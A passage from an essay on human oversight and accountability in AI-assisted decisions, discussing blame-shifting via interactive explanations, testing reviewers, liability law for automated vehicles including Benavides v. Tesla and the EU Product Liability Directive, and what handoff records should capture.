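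For slower decisions, *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) proposes that the person and the system explain issues to each other and discuss what should change, with the final agreement left to the person. A bank could work this way when it revises its lending rules. But giving final agreement provides meaningful control only if the person has time to consider the decision and learns enough from the discussion to disagree. Otherwise, she is the obvious person to blame for a decision she didn't meaningfully control.

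### Explanations that nobody requested

Interactive explanation creates a new way to shift blame. Suppose the officer refuses the applicant and the payment record later proves wrong. The bank's log shows that the officer never pressed the button marked "Why this score?" The bank can now say that the answer was available and she failed to ask for it, whereas with a static explanation it would have had to defend what it told her.

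Herrera and colleagues, who acknowledge this risk, recommend research into resisting such misuse, including checks that different people receive consistent explanations, but they do not set out when a failure to ask would be the user's fault. Four conditions seem necessary:

- **Time:** She could have asked and read the answer within the minute she had.
- **Reason:** Something in the file should have made her suspicious.
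- **Value:** A true answer would have helped to reveal the error.
- **Authority:** She could have changed the decision once she knew.

The officer does not meet the first condition if her employer allows one minute per file, and the button probably fails the third. Pressing it would have shown her that the system deducted three points for the missed payment, which is true whether or not the applicant actually missed it. The log therefore shows that she did not press the button, but it does not show that pressing it would have prevented the mistake.

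In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who could question a language-model agent abandoned far more of their correct decisions when the AI disagreed than people who saw only the prediction did. If those results hold in a real bank, a loan officer who ignores such a tool may be making the more careful choice. Her employer should have to show that the tool helps before blaming her for not using it.

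Explanations can also protect the person who makes the decision. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) argues that people in high-stakes work need explanations to justify their decisions to others. An officer who can show the system's output and explain why it seemed reasonable is harder to scapegoat.

*Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2020) describes a form that British breast-screening staff used to record their readings. The radiographer noted what the woman had told her, such as pain in one arm. The first radiologist added a comment for the second, who then wrote her own. Each entry helped the next person do her job and later showed what its writer had known. The computer-aided detection tool that some radiologists tried could not contribute in this way, because it marked suspicious areas without giving a reason.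 Radiologists had to come up with their own reasons for its marks from experience, such as that it often picked up flaws along the edge of the film.

Procter and colleagues add that organisations can use such records to hold staff accountable for past actions, and that designers need to consider this. People may write less freely if they expect managers to search their notes for mistakes. An officer who fears that her questions to the system will make her look ignorant may stop asking them.

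### Whether oversight protects the public or the institution

In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. He found that the policies rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests people cannot do well, such as spotting a model's errors. He concludes that these policies give a false sense of security and let agencies justify adopting flawed systems on the ground that a person has the final say. He also argues that they shift responsibility from the officials and companies behind a system to the employees who operate it.

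Oversight can be tested. Suppose an agency puts 50 wrong recommendations among 450 correct ones in a set of practice files, and its officer overrules 10 of the wrong ones (20%) and 9 of the correct ones (2%). If the model is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 real cases and she overrules at the same rates, she will correct 20 errors and introduce 18. Her review then reduces the number of wrong decisions only from 100 to 98, although the agency can truthfully say that an officer reviewed every case and changed 38 of them.

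Now the agency gives her the original records and eight minutes per file, and she overrules 35 of the 50 wrong recommendations and again 9 of the correct ones. In 1,000 real cases, 30 of the model's errors would remain and she would add 18, for a total of 48 wrong decisions, about half as many as without her oversight. The job title and the legal requirement are the same in both arrangements, so both satisfy a rule that merely requires a human reviewer.

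Green's own proposal is similar. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system. The reply therefore accepts his conditions more than it refutes him. But practice files contain only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and officers may be more careful when they suspect a test. Even excellent oversight does not settle whether an agency should score families or benefit claimants at all.

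Resources matter for the people affected too. Herrmann suggests that a human intermediary should convey the explanation to them. If an agency pays for a model but not for that intermediary, its clerks will face questions they cannot answer.

### How the law divides responsibility

The law can separate blame from compensation, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 clearly does. When an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the person who could take control, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and the condition of the car. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator for the driving and can be fined or lose its authorisation. Under a 2018 act, an injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then seek the money from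 the manufacturer.

After a transition demand, the user's immunity lasts only until the end of a transition period, which must give her enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely during that period. Once it ends, she is answerable as the driver, even if she has not touched the controls. The feature must still be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

This rule is clear, but it makes the user's legal position depend on how much time has passed. A person who takes the wheel at the last moment may face a situation that the car created and she does not yet understand. A court would have to ask how a careful and competent driver would have managed in her position, which raises the question of practical ability again. No driver can rely on the immunity yet, because the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

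The immunity would not cover a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In Benavides v. Tesla, a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility for a crash involving Autopilot. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S at 62 mph through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing next to it.

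The jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. Most of that total was attributed to McGee, who had settled earlier. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

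The verdict partly fits what Awad and colleagues found, because the jury assigned the human driver twice as much responsibility as the company. But the punitive award is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, so this jury did not react weakly to the machine's part. Jurors heard evidence about how Tesla had described Autopilot as well as how the car behaved. A company can share the blame for a driver's overreliance if it encouraged too much trust in the system. Britain's 2024 act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

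The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports the company, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both sides can accept that McGee was careless, but they disagree about whether this excuses a company that could have expected it.

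The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives victims a stronger position on this point. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced if another person's mistake also contributed to the damage. If a court found the car defective on facts like those in Florida, the manufacturer could owe the victims their full losses, but not punitive damages, under the directive, and could then try to recover part of the money from the driver.

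| Law | What it decides | Effect of the driver's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Whether the user can be prosecuted for how the car drives | Immunity while the feature drives, until the transition period ends |
| Florida law, as applied in Benavides | How much each party pays | The jury reduces the company's share of the compensation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Whether the manufacturer compensates the victim | No reduction for a third party's mistake, though the victim's own fault can count |

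The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so a wrongly refused loan falls outside it. The refused applicant would have to rely on data protection, consumer or contract law.

### What a handoff record must show

All these rules need evidence of who had control at a given moment. A crash in Texas shows why a log of whether the automation was on is not enough. In June 2026 the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and a driver whose Model 3 had crashed into her home in Katy. The driver said that the car was on Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB has since found that the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Autopilot could therefore have been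 on while the driver was controlling the speed.

In Benavides, McGee had also pressed the accelerator, but the jury still found Tesla partly responsible. A pedal reading can show who commanded the speed, but not whether the driver understood what pressing the pedal would do or whether the car should have warned him. Control includes power and practical ability, so a useful record has to cover both.

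| What the record must settle | Entries needed | What the Tempe data contained |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the power to act | The active mode, software version and any override, with exact times | The system was driving until 0.02 seconds before impact |
| What the system had detected | Its classifications, predictions and planned actions | Herzberg at 5.6 seconds, and a collision course at 1.2 |
| What it told the person | Each message, when it began and how the person received it | One alert at 0.2 seconds |
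| What the person did | Steering, pedals, clicks, questions and acceptance of control | Steering at 0.02 seconds, braking after the impact |
| Whether she was able to act | Where she was looking, the time she had and the information in front of her | Her gaze on the console until about one second before |
| Which safeguards were working | Every protection switched off, and who approved it | The Volvo's warning and braking, disabled by design |

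The record of the Tempe crash was unusually full. Vasquez, the operator, told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no such activity. But her phone was out of the camera's view, so investigators could not tell from her gaze alone which device she was looking at. A slight communication delay also left it unclear whether the car had begun to slow down before she took the wheel. All parts of such a record need to be timed by the same clock, because investigators may have to determine the order of events that are tenths of a second apart.

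UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to have a recorder that logs when the automated driving system switches on or off, issues a takeover request or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These records cover the first row of the table and part of the third. The recorder does not have to store where the driver was looking or what the sensors had detected, so its records are better evidence of who had control than of who was able to act.

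For the bank, the record might show that the file reached the officer at 10:02, that her screen left out the applicant's objection, and that she confirmed the refusal 40 seconds later. The 40 seconds looks careless unless the record also shows that 200 files were waiting and that her manager had set a limit of one minute. If a log covers only the employee's behaviour, the employee will nearly always appear to be at fault. The organisation's decisions about staffing, time limits and disabled safeguards therefore belong in the same record, with the names of those who made them.

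The company that might be liable usually holds the data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key crash data in the Benavides case, and that an expert working for the victims then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data. Herrera and colleagues recommend audit logs that authorised people can search and nobody can alter. Keeping a copy with an independent body would add protection, and both the operator and the injured person should be able to obtain the parts that concern them. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil claims for damages, so a family that sues needs the underlying data.

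The EU directive gives companies a reason to keep good records. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The rule does not help an employee whose employer blames her, because she is not claiming compensation for a defective product. She needs a right to see the log before a disciplinary hearing, including the entries about her manager.
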